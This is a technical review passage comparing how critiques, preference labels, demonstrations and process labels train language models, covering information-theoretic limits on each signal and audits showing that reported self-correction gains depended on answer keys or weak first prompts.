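# Information or Correction? Controlled Comparisons of Critiques, Preferences, Demonstrations and Process Labels in Training Language Models

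## Training signals and what a fair comparison holds fixed

A large language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Developers then train it further, in a stage called post-training, to answer questions and solve problems instead of merely continuing text. Post-training needs some signal about what a good response looks like. A demonstration is a complete worked response that the model learns to imitate. A preference label records which of two responses is better. An outcome label marks a whole response, for example as right or wrong, while a process label marks each step. A critique is written feedback on a particular response. People or other models can supply any of these signals. The model that supplies demonstrations or target probabilities is the teacher, the one that judges or comments on responses is the critic, and the one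 in training is the student.

Many studies report that one signal trains a better student than another, but the signals often differ in both form and task information, meaning whatever they reveal about the correct answer or method. When critiques from a critic with an answer key beat right-or-wrong marks, the reason may be that written criticism corrects a model well. It may also be that the critiques revealed information from the answer key.

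The distinction matters most when a model is better at a task than its supervisor. If critiques win because the critic knows more than the student, the result is poor evidence about cases where the critic knows less. Demonstrations already face this limit. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that distillation (training a student to match a teacher) does not apply to frontier models, which have no stronger model to learn from, and that people cannot write demonstrations at the scale required. The paper proposes text feedback as a middle course, richer than a score and easier to produce than a full solution. Whether text feedback avoids the limit depends on what the critic must know to write it.

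### One wrong product, five replies

Suppose a model has to compute 17 × 24. It splits the problem into 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 58, adds the two and answers 398. The second product should be 68 and the answer 408. *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents* (Hillier, Tan and Jiang, 2024) uses a similar mistake, 18 + 17 = 25, to distinguish a label ("incorrect") from a preferred answer and from a remark that the learner forgot to carry. The multiplication has more steps, so it can show finer differences between kinds of feedback.

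The reply "wrong" is an outcome label. It rules out 398 but doesn't show the student where the mistake is. Process labels would mark 17 × 20 = 340 right and 17 × 4 = 58 wrong, but the last line, 340 + 58 = 398, is harder to label because the addition is correct and the total is not. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that process labels tend to record whether a step is correct, which doesn't necessarily mean that the response is on the right path. Outcome labels can miss errors that cancel. A student who took 17 × 20 to be 350 and 17 × 4 to be 58 would still arrive at 408, and the answer would be labelled "right".

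A preference for 408 over 398 seems nearly as sparse by itself, but the pair includes a response that ends in 408, which is also a demonstration if it shows its working. The value of that demonstration depends heavily on who wrote it. Lambert reports that for two openly released models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the preferred responses came from the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3 and the rejected ones from the 0.6-billion-parameter version. Training on such pairs therefore exposes a student to a lot of a larger model's work.

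"Check the second product" is a critique that locates the error and leaves the repair to the student. "17 × 4 is 68" also counts as a critique, but it leaves the student only the addition of 340 and 68. The full solution to 17 × 24 (17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408) is a demonstration, and it adds to the second critique only a line the student already had and an easy sum. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) formally distinguishes a demonstration, which is independent of anything the learner did, from a correction, which improves a particular attempt. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a demonstration usually covers a whole episode and a correction a few steps. In a problem this short, the difference in length almost vanishes, and a critique and a demonstration can have practically the same content.

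Research on tutoring uses the term "answer leakage" for feedback that gives away the answer it was meant only to guide the student towards. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) tests language models as tutors and counts as leakage any intermediate value on the solution path, and any hint so specific that it allows only one next thought. Under its rubric, "17 × 4 is 68" is clearly a leak. "Check the second product" is a doubtful case, and the judge must count doubtful cases as leaks.

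Surveys often order signals by form. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) orders training methods by how much they compress verbal feedback, starting with uncompressed critiques, then step labels, then preferences. This ordering is a reasonable guide to how much information a signal can carry, but form doesn't determine how much a particular signal does carry, as the two one-sentence critiques of 398 show.

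### How a signal changes the student

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the student to reproduce a target response $y$ to a prompt $x$, token by token. It minimises

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the student assigns to each token given the ones before it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a separate reward model to preference labels, then adjusts the student so that responses with high reward become more likely. With labels from an AI judge the method is RLAIF. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$, the reward model's loss is

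$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model. It widens the gap between chosen and rejected responses in the student itself, measured against a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with a constant $\beta$ that controls how far the student may drift:

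$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_c) - s(y_r)]\big), \qquad s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $s(y)$ measures how much more likely the student makes a response than the reference model does.

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to one problem, gives each a reward $r_i$, and reinforces those that beat the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

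If one attempt in eight reaches 408, that attempt becomes more likely and the other seven less so.

Distillation trains the student to match a teacher. The ordinary kind uses text that the teacher wrote, whereas on-policy distillation uses responses that the student itself has just produced and lets the teacher score every token:

$$A_t = \log \frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)}{p_{\text{student}}(y_t)},$$

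where each $p$ is the probability that the model in question gives to the token $y_t$ after the problem and the response so far. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this version, which scores only the token that the student sampled, as the lightest and most common. A good teacher gives "58" a low probability after "17 × 4 =", so the penalty lands on the slip. In on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), the method of *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), the teacher is a copy of the student that also sees a reference solution, a verified worked solution to the problem. Such material is privileged information: the teacher has it during training and the student never sees it.

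### What else changes with the signal

Replacing one training signal with another can also change who supplies the knowledge. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the critic sees the correct answer and the student's failed attempt, so it can comment on problems that it cannot solve. The benefit of giving the teacher the answer varies widely by task. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) let a student try each problem up to ten times, with a teacher commenting after every failure. When the teacher had the answer, the share of puzzles that students solved rose from 19.5 to 46.3 per cent for linguistic puzzles, but only from 36.2 to 40.8 per cent for grid puzzles. On olympiad mathematics, accuracy averaged over the ten turns rose from 0.428 to 0.475, and a full solution did no better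 (0.471). Their explanation is that the answer helps when the teacher would otherwise be unsure of the correction.

The amount each label reveals can also vary, even with the same critic. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026) compares written feedback designs by how well learners revise their answers, both with and without the messages that leaked the answer. When those messages were excluded, three differences between designs remained significant and two did not, though the smaller sample may partly explain this. Leak rates also depend on how a leak is defined. Cupiał and colleagues found leaks in no more than 5 per cent of their teachers' messages, but they asked the judge to count only disclosures that trivially helped the student. Many more messages would count as leaks under Zhao and colleagues' rubric.

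Coverage, meaning which problems a method actually learns from, is easier to overlook. Two methods given the same list of problems can learn from different parts of it. A preference label needs a better and a worse response to the same problem. GRPO needs a group with mixed results, because a group of eight failures has no spread in reward and so produces no update. Critiques usually go only to failed attempts. In *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026), changing the source of preference labels lowered success by 1.41 points on a simulated shopping task and 3.13 on a household task. The paper acknowledges that this swap changed the source of the evidence, the content of the labels and their coverage, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of them.

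A fair comparison also holds computation fixed, because a critique normally comes with another attempt, which can improve results by itself. In Cupiał and colleagues' experiment on olympiad mathematics, ten attempts without feedback raised accuracy by 20.7 points, the student's own feedback raised it by 24.7, and feedback from the best external teacher raised it by 36.9. Retries alone therefore accounted for more than half of the best teacher's apparent benefit. On the other three tasks, the share was between about 43 and 51 per cent. If anything, these shares are too low, since the 36.9 comes from picking the strongest teacher for each student. The experiment tested revision within one session, without training, but a study that trains on revised answers must also account for the extra attempts.

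The last difference is the feedback mechanism, which is how a signal acts on the learner, whether through imitation, comparison, penalties for errors, or correction of its own attempts. This is usually the difference a study is designed to test. For example, the student can get the same fact, "17 × 4 is 68", from an SFT target that includes it or from the scores of a teacher that has it in context while scoring what the student wrote.

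### Three explanations of the same gain

Suppose a student trained with critiques like "17 × 4 is 68" ends up better at multiplication than one trained with "wrong". One explanation is that the critiques supplied task information, in this case products that the student lacked. If so, deleting the products from the critiques should shrink the advantage towards zero, and demonstrations with the same products should work about as well as the original critiques.

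The mechanism explanation attributes the advantage to where and how the correction is applied, for instance to the student's own error instead of to text the student would never write. If so, the advantage should survive when every method has the same information. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* gives a reason to take this seriously, because it shows that a model's critique of a failed attempt can be sound even when its continuation of that attempt is not. On problems the teacher could usually solve, it succeeded 82 per cent of the time from the start of the problem but only 29 per cent from late in the student's failed attempt, often because it carried the student's error through to the same wrong answer. Yet when the same teacher was asked to list the errors without an answer key, between 73 and 81 per cent of those it flagged were real, however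 badly it did at continuing. The test did not measure how many errors it missed.

The third possibility is elicitation, in which training brings out an ability the student already had. Perhaps the student already gets 17 × 4 right on most tries, and any training that made it write out its products and check them would have produced the same gain. The gain should then persist when the content is removed from the signal, and perhaps even when the content is wrong, and it should depend more on the student's earlier training than on the signal. Lambert sets out an elicitation theory of post-training and cites OLMoE, a small open model. Its average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when its developers revised the post-training and left most of the pretraining unchanged. Lambert expects the theory to hold only for lighter training recipes, now that leading developers use far more computation for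 reinforcement learning. Elicitation is most plausible with small models and short runs, which controlled comparisons of signals tend to use.

These predictions overlap, and ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time) seldom separate them cleanly. The critique-guided method raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's average on six mathematics benchmarks to 54.7, from 50.1 with ordinary on-policy distillation. Removing the correct answer from the feedback lowered the average by 0.85 points. Keeping the answer but removing the critique lowered it by 5.90, to below ordinary distillation, probably because the student learned to state answers without deriving them. Replacing both with generic feedback lowered it by only 1.46. So roughly two-thirds of the gain remained when the student saw neither the answer nor a specific critique, which counts against a simple information account.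 But the critic normally works from the correct answer and attaches a short fix to each error, so removing the answer from the feedback does not necessarily remove what the answer contributed. The method also restarts the student at the last error the critic found. If the generic-feedback variant kept that restart point, the student still received a rough indication of where the error was. Each variant also had only one training run, and differences of about half a point are within the noise.

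### Controls

Five controls do most of the work of separating these explanations.

| Control | What the experimenter does | In the example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same teacher | Takes every signal from one model | One model writes both the critique and the full solution | The solution may still reveal more |
| Same judge | Takes every form of label from one judge | One judge marks 398 wrong, marks the step 58 wrong, and prefers 408 | A mark per step still reveals more than one mark |
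| Same data | Keeps problems and responses, changes the training method | The pair 408 and 398 goes to SFT and to DPO | SFT makes no use of 398 |
| Content removed | Cuts the feedback down to a verdict or score | "17 × 4 is 68" becomes "wrong" | The training objective often changes as well |
| Content replaced | Substitutes feedback that is wrong or belongs elsewhere | "17 × 4 is 68" becomes "13 × 6 is 78" | Bad feedback may do harm of its own |

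Removing the content of feedback to test its effect can also change the training objective. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026) tests whether language critiques help an agent more than numerical rewards. Its control keeps the two-stage procedure, in which a model first learns to produce the feedback and then guides the agent's training, but it must replace the language model with a reward predictor that uses a different loss. Any difference in the results could therefore come from the lost content or from the new objective.

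A control can replace the text in a training signal while keeping its format. *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026) trains a model to judge edited images from preference labels and written explanations. Its controls change only the text and keep the same 200,000 training samples, preference labels and architecture. Explanations that did not match their samples hurt performance substantially, so the gain did not come simply from adding text. However, mismatched explanations mislead the model as well as withholding information, so a comparison with them can overstate how much the evaluative content contributed. Short neutral descriptions of the images are a better baseline for that estimate. They helped somewhat compared with preference labels alone, but less than matched explanations did.

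## How much information each signal can carry

Removing or replacing a signal's content tests its value indirectly. Information theory gives a more direct measure of how much information the student could get from a signal, but only as an upper limit.

The theory measures a message by how much it surprises whoever receives it. An outcome to which the receiver gave probability $P$ carries $\log_2(1/P)$ bits, its surprisal. A fair coin toss carries one bit, and an outcome the receiver was certain of carries none. Entropy, written $H$, is the average surprisal over all possible outcomes, so it measures how uncertain the receiver is beforehand. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about one thing that comes from seeing another:

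$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X),$$

where $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains after seeing $X$. Description length is the number of bits it takes to write data down with the help of a model. If sender and receiver already share the model, it is the total surprisal of the data under that model.

The student that answered 398 had computed 17 × 4 as 58. Suppose it gets this product right on a quarter of its tries, and that this frequency is the probability it assigns to 68. The critique "17 × 4 is 68" then carries two bits about the product. The verdict "wrong" carries only 0.42 bits, since the student was already likely to be wrong.

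### A ceiling for each signal

For a student with success rate $p$, a right-or-wrong mark carries on average

$$H(R) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, where $R$ is the reward. This reaches its maximum of one bit at $p = 0.5$ and is 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10 per cent. A preference label also chooses between two possibilities, so it has the same ceiling of one bit. The ceiling applies to the label alone and leaves out whatever the two responses themselves teach.

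*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) extends the count to reinforcement learning with $k$ attempts per prompt. The student wrote the attempts, so without marks they contain nothing useful about the task. The useful information is therefore at most $k \cdot H(R)$ bits. For eight attempts at a 10 per cent success rate, this limit is about 3.75 bits. GRPO uses less, because all eight attempts fail 43 per cent of the time, which produces no update.

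The information in a demonstration equals its description length under the student, which is the SFT loss from the previous section measured in bits. At an assumed 0.4 bits per token, a 300-token solution carries 120 bits, 32 times as much as the eight marks. Much of this information is about wording irrelevant to the task, such as whether the solution opens with "First" or "We compute".

| Signal | Ceiling | Worked value |
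|---|---|---|
| Outcome label | 1 bit | 0.47 bits at 10% success |
| Outcome labels on $k$ attempts | $k$ bits | 3.75 bits for eight attempts at 10% success |
| Preference label | 1 bit | 0.47 bits if the student is already 90% sure of the verdict |
| Process labels | 1 bit per step | 10 bits for ten steps, or 3.5 if every step after the first error counts as wrong |
| Critique | Surprisal of its text | 2 bits for the product in "17 × 4 is 68", plus wording |
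| Demonstration | Surprisal of its text | 120 bits for 300 tokens at 0.4 bits each |

How much more information a student gets from seeing the correct answer than from a right-or-wrong mark depends on how often it succeeds. The essay *bits per sample*, on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, compares the two for a one-token answer. Showing the answer carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the student's success rate. For a student that succeeds once in 100,000 tries, that is 16.6 bits, against 0.00018 for a mark. At a success rate of one half, both carry one bit. The correct answer always settles whether an attempt was right, so on average it can't carry less information than the mark. The mark's figure is higher above one half only because the first formula measures surprise at one particular answer, while the second averages over both verdicts.

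### How little a student may need to store

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model and trains a small set of added weights. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* uses a count like these to predict that even a small LoRA has enough capacity for reinforcement learning. It estimates that training on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, supplies at most 320,000 bits, while the smallest standard LoRA for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million weights. In the experiments, that LoRA did as well as training the whole model.

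Pretraining needs far more capacity in the model's weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 has about 3 bits of weights per training token.

Morris and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with GRPO on 8,523 hard mathematics problems while allowing only 13 numbers to change. At 16 bits each, those numbers hold 208 bits, the same as 26 letters of plain text. The model averaged 50.1 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.3 before training and 55.2 when every weight could change. (The 40.3 and 55.2 come from an earlier paper whose training recipe they followed.) Training supplied roughly 200,000 marks, but changing just 208 bits produced about two-thirds of the gain from training every weight.

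An update that small can't contain many new facts or methods, but it could contain an instruction to write longer solutions. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and only the style had to change. A comparison between model families gives this elicitation account some support. Llama models needed about ten times as many trainable parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, perhaps because Qwen's pretraining included similar problems. All of the experiments used mathematics, so other subjects may need larger updates.

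The paper also compares reinforcement learning with SFT on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With 13 parameters, reinforcement learning reached 91 per cent and SFT reached 83. With 120, the scores were 95 and 84. Morris and colleagues argue that SFT cannot separate the useful parts of a demonstration from the incidental ones, so the model must store both, whereas in reinforcement learning, whatever correlates with reward accumulates over repeated attempts and the rest cancels out.

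The comparison doesn't establish this, though it is plausible. The SFT targets were solutions that the student had not written, so the two methods also differed in whose text the student learned from. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the paper gives the untrained model's score as 76 per cent in its discussion of this experiment but 88.2 per cent in its table of results. If the higher figure is right, SFT with 13 parameters made the model worse.

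### Processing labels adds no information

The data-processing inequality limits what RLHF can gain by fitting a reward model to preference labels instead of training the student on them directly. For any function $t$,

$$I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y).$$

Let $X$ be the labelled responses, $Y$ whatever makes a response good, and $t$ the procedure that fits the reward model. The reward model then holds no more information about good responses than the labels did. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, add that sampling new responses from the student can't create any either. So if RLHF beats DPO on the same labels, extra task information is not the reason. (They attribute the advantage to tasks on which judging a response is easier than producing one.)

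The argument holds only if the reward model adds no information of its own, a condition that experiments can easily violate. If the reward model starts from a larger pretrained model than the student does, or is trained on additional labels, the inequality no longer rules out an information advantage.

A similar limit applies to critiques. A critic with an answer key can reveal no more about the answer than the key contains, though that may be far more than the student knows. A student that criticises its own work without a key adds no information beyond what its weights and the problem already contain. Self-criticism still sometimes helps, which suggests that Shannon's measure doesn't capture everything that makes a critique useful.

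### What a limited student can use

The measure does not account for the computation needed to work out an answer. The answer 408 follows from the question "17 × 24", so a mark, a critique and a full solution would all carry zero bits for a reasoner with unlimited computing power. The counts above are positive only because they are based on the student's own probabilities.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build this limitation into the definition. They let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of predictors that an observer can actually use, and define

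$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X),$$

where $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the lowest average surprisal that any predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve, without or with sight of $X$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. Their example is an encrypted message. In Shannon's sense it contains as much information as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For an ordinary reader it contains almost none, and decryption creates usable information even though the data-processing inequality forbids any increase in the ordinary kind.

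Like decrypting a message, solving 17 × 24 by writing out 17 × 20 and 17 × 4 adds no information in Shannon's sense, but it may make the answer predictable for a student that could not get there in one step. The same is true of a self-written critique or a reward model's scores. Information could therefore still explain why these signals help, if "information" means what the student can use. But that explanation is harder to distinguish from one based on mechanism, because part of what a mechanism does is put existing information into a form the student can learn from.

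Usable information still makes no distinction between patterns and noise in a text. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate the two. Among all programs $P$ that run within a time limit, they select the one that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)],$$

the length of the program plus the average surprisal of the data under it. They call the first term epiplexity and treat it as the structure a limited learner can extract. The second term is what remains unpredictable. A configuration file full of random keys has a great deal of the second and almost none of the first. On this view, a demonstration's 120 bits are a poor guide to its value, because a solution with erratic wording would have a higher count and teach no more. Epiplexity doesn't settle relevance either, since it counts all learnable structure whether or not a given task needs it.

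### What demonstrations should teach

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, argues that reinforcement learning works so well on so few bits because those bits are relevant. The reward concerns only success at the task, whereas most of the loss in SFT concerns incidental tokens. As evidence, the essay notes that SFT on a model's own successful attempts tends to do worse than reinforcement learning, even though SFT gets a signal from every token. But SFT on successes also discards the failures, which reinforcement learning penalises, so relevance may not be the whole explanation.

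Gu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should SFT Learn?*, try to pick out the relevant tokens of a demonstration. They take a frozen copy of the student and compare how well it predicts each token with and without the problem in view:

$$i_t = \log a_t - \log b_t.$$

Here $a_t$ is the probability the copy assigns to token $t$ given the problem and the solution so far, and $b_t$ is the probability given only the solution so far.

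They then divide $i_t$ by the token's surprisal without the problem, clip the result to between 0 and 1, and give tokens with high scores more weight in training. They tested the method on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with 30,000 demonstrations, and measured the average share of correct answers over sixteen attempts at each problem. Before this training, the model scored 16.5 per cent. Ordinary SFT lowered this to 13.8, while weighted SFT raised it to 31.5, ahead of GRPO at 28.0. Without the information score, the weighted method reached only 21.9.

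Both kinds of SFT used the same demonstrations, and the weighted version took its weights from a frozen copy of the student, so the weighting added no outside information about the task. The 17.7-point difference must therefore come from how training used the demonstrations or from abilities the student already had. The small gain from more data supports this conclusion. The weighted method scored 28.9 with 1,000 demonstrations and never more than 31.5 with up to 100,000.

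The running example suggests why elicitation is the more likely of the two. After "17 × 4 =", the frozen model predicts much the same token whether or not the problem is in its context, so "68" gets a score near zero. High scores go to tokens that can be predicted only from the problem, such as the first "17". The training weight also shrinks when the student gives a token a low probability. A student that can't compute 17 × 4 would therefore learn little about it from this method, which mostly strengthens what the student can nearly do already.

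A model that learns more from the demonstrations can also get worse at older tasks. *InfoSFT* (2026) is another method that weights tokens by an information measure. Between its gentlest and most aggressive training settings, its student's score on a new science task rose from 46.8 to 70.0, while its average on older tests of instruction-following, mathematics and coding fell from 77.9 to 72.8.

### Demonstrations against marks on bit strings

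Somerstep, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, prove conditions under which demonstrations beat right-or-wrong marks in a simple setting. The model answers each prompt with a string of $T$ bits. SFT trains the model on $n$ correct strings to predict the next bit. Best-of-N selection leaves the base model unchanged and fits a reward model to marks on $n$ of the base model's own strings. For each prompt, it then draws $N$ new strings from the base model and returns the one the reward model scores highest.

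SFT has the advantage over best-of-N when its class of predictors contains the true rule and the demonstrations follow that rule exactly. Its error is then at most on the order of $d\log T/n$, where $d$ measures the richness of the class. If only the last bit affects the reward, the error bound for best-of-N grows linearly with $T$, and for some classes no choice of $N$ avoids this. This is probably because demonstrations show every intermediate bit, whereas a learner rewarded only for the last bit has to infer the others. If the reward depends on the whole string being right, the error bound for best-of-N also grows only with $\log T$.

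Best-of-N can outperform SFT when no predictor in the class reproduces the demonstrations perfectly. SFT trains only on correct prefixes, but in use the student continues from its own output, so one early mistake can make everything after it wrong. Somerstep and colleagues construct a case in which SFT picks a predictor that never gets the last bit right, although another predictor in the same class always does. Best-of-N avoids this failure, and its success rate approaches one if some reward model in its class comes close to reproducing the marks.

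Varied demonstrations cause a different problem. Suppose every demonstration ends correctly but has intermediate bits that differ from those the true rule would produce. SFT may then need a number of examples proportional to $T$, and with fewer its success rate can stay at one half. The best-of-N bound for finite classes doesn't depend on $T$. This is a simple case of the wording problem, since the extra bits in the demonstrations are unrelated to the reward.

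Every best-of-N result requires the base model to produce a correct string with some minimum probability $\alpha$ on every prompt. The proofs use $N = -\log n/\log(1-\alpha)$ draws per prompt, where $n$ is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples, that is about 87 draws at $\alpha = 0.1$ and more than 900 at $\alpha = 0.01$. Best-of-N therefore gets much more computation at test time than SFT, and it never improves the base model. The cases in which SFT fails are constructed examples, which prove that such tasks exist but not how common they are.

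### Written feedback as elimination

Counting the bits in a critique is difficult because the same content can be worded in many ways. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) instead measures which hypotheses about the task the feedback rules out. In the paper's setting, an agent makes attempts and receives written feedback but never sees its reward. It considers a set of hypotheses, each describing the task in a way that determines the reward of every possible attempt. A verifier checks whether a hypothesis is consistent with the feedback so far.

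An attempt can still teach the agent something if two hypotheses fit all the earlier feedback but disagree about the attempt's reward. The transfer eluder dimension is the length of the longest series in which every attempt meets this condition. The series is shorter when each piece of feedback rules out more hypotheses.

They work this out for a solution with $L$ steps and $|S|$ options at each step. The last column below applies their growth rates to five steps with ten options each. The rates leave out constant factors, so the values in that column are only rough indications of scale.

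| Feedback | Growth rate | Five steps, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all the steps are correct | $\lvert S\rvert^L$ | 100,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | $\lvert S\rvert L$ | 50 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | $L$ | 5 |
| All the correct steps | 1 | 1 |

Identifying one solution among 100,000 takes 16.6 bits, and marking a random guess right or wrong supplies only 0.00018 bits on average. The position of the first wrong step carries at most 2.6 bits, but it lets the agent solve the problem one step at a time, so the number of guesses needed no longer grows exponentially with the number of steps. A critique such as "check the second product" can therefore be very useful without revealing any of the answer.

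Full demonstrations always score highest on this measure, so it can't explain an experiment in which critiques beat demonstrations from the same teacher. The theory covers an agent that works on a single problem without changing its weights, and such an agent needs nothing beyond the full solution. Training is meant to improve performance on later problems, where practice at finding and repairing errors might help more than having seen a full solution.

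The measure is also based on the worst case for how the agent interprets feedback. If the feedback names the best action but reveals nothing about the others, the dimension can be infinite, even though a language model would just follow the advice. Xu, Nie and colleagues point out that nobody can estimate the dimension directly for a language model.

An agent's success depends on how it uses feedback as well as on what the feedback contains. In *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026), the agent treats written feedback as clues to hidden constraints and tests each constraint it infers before relying on it. On a film-recommendation task, this method succeeded 73 per cent of the time within 20 attempts and 86 per cent within 60, compared with 42 and 48 per cent for the best prompting methods.

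### From ceilings to explanations

Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and direct training on preference labels reach the same solution if the reward model and the student can express the same reward functions and both optimisations are exact. With a reference model and some further assumptions, RLHF and DPO also reach the same solution. If they give different results on the same labels in an experiment, at least one of these assumptions must have failed, and the search for an explanation can start there.

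A win for the richer signal is much harder to interpret. If critiques beat right-or-wrong marks, they could probably carry more information, but that doesn't show whether they won by supplying facts, by correcting the student's own errors or by eliciting an ability it already had. There is also no fixed relation between bits and accuracy. In Morris and colleagues' experiment, 208 bits of stored change accompanied a gain of almost ten points, while using a hundred times as many demonstrations improved Gu and colleagues' weighted method by at most 2.6 points. Whether the two bits in "17 × 4 is 68" make any difference depends on what the student would have done without them, which researchers can learn only by withholding them in an experiment.

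## Self-correction studies rerun with equal prompts and no answer key

Self-correction is one way to test whether criticism helps when it adds no outside information. A model answers a question, writes feedback on its own answer and then answers again, with no training. Several studies from 2022 and 2023 reported large gains from this method, but later audits found that many of these gains depended on information that did not come from the feedback.

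### An answer key that decides when to stop

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined two methods, RCI and Reflexion, that checked every attempt against the correct answer. If the attempt was right, the loop ended, and if it was wrong, the model criticised it and tried again. The model never saw the correct answer, but it effectively received an outcome label on each attempt.

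A formula from Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, makes the effect of this label clear. One round of revision changes accuracy by

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,h,$$

where $a$ is the accuracy of the first answers, $r$ is the recovery rate (the share of wrong answers that revision puts right) and $h$ is the harm rate (the share of right answers that it spoils). An answer key sets $h$ to zero. Revision can then only help, however badly the model judges its own work.

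Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without the answer key, for up to two rounds of revision. Besides GSM8K, they used CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts.

| Model and test | First answer (%) | Revised, with key | Revised, no key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
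| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Accuracy rose in all six cases with the answer key and fell in all six without it. GPT-4 answered only 100 or 200 questions per test, and some of the differences are small for samples of that size, but none of the six results without the key suggests a gain from self-criticism alone.

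The largest gain with an answer key was on CommonSenseQA, where GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8 to 89.7 per cent. Random guessing could have produced most of that gain without any criticism. Each question has five options. If a model used the same key to tell when to stop, replaced each wrong answer with a random pick from the other four, and then replaced any that were still wrong with a random pick from the remaining three, it would reach 87.9 per cent.

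The drop to 41.8 per cent without an answer key was probably due in part to the prompt, an instruction to find problems with the answer, which implied that there were some. Huang and colleagues therefore tried three prompts with more neutral wording on two other models. Two rounds of self-correction did not help GPT-4-Turbo, whose score on GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1.5 points, or one to three questions out of 200. Self-correction clearly harmed the weaker model, Llama 2, which lost 20 to 32 points.

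### A requirement moved into the first prompt

Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023) had a different problem. In one task, the model had to write coherent text using all of 20 to 30 listed words, and it was scored on the share it used. The first prompt gave the list and some examples but did not clearly state that every word had to appear. The model received that requirement only at the revision stage, when the feedback prompt implied it by asking which words were missing.

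Huang and colleagues reran the experiment on GPT-3.5, first with the original prompts and then with a new initial prompt that asked for a reasonable paragraph including all the words.

| First prompt | First response, 1 call (%) | After self-correction, 7 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Original, as Madaan and colleagues reported it | 44.0 | 67.0 |
| Original, rerun | 53.0 | 61.1 |
| New, with the requirement stated | 81.8 | 75.1 |

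A single call with the new prompt scored 20.7 points higher than seven calls of self-correction with the old prompt. Applying self-correction to the new prompt's responses lowered their score by 6.7 points.

Besides stating the requirement, the new prompt asked for a paragraph, whereas the examples in the old prompt were single sentences. A paragraph has more room for 30 words, so adding the requirement may not account for the whole 28.8-point improvement in first responses. The measure also doesn't cover how well the text reads, which revision might have improved. Still, the original gain is poor evidence that a model benefits from criticising its own work, because the feedback prompt included an instruction that would have helped more in the first prompt.

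### How many studies had these flaws

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turned these objections into criteria and applied them to a wider set of papers. An experiment uses oracle information if its correction stage relies on something unavailable in real use, such as the correct answer. It has a weak first prompt if easy changes to the instructions or examples would have improved the first response. More generally, a fair test starts from the "best-possible" first response, which uses any tool, document or instruction available to the correction stage.

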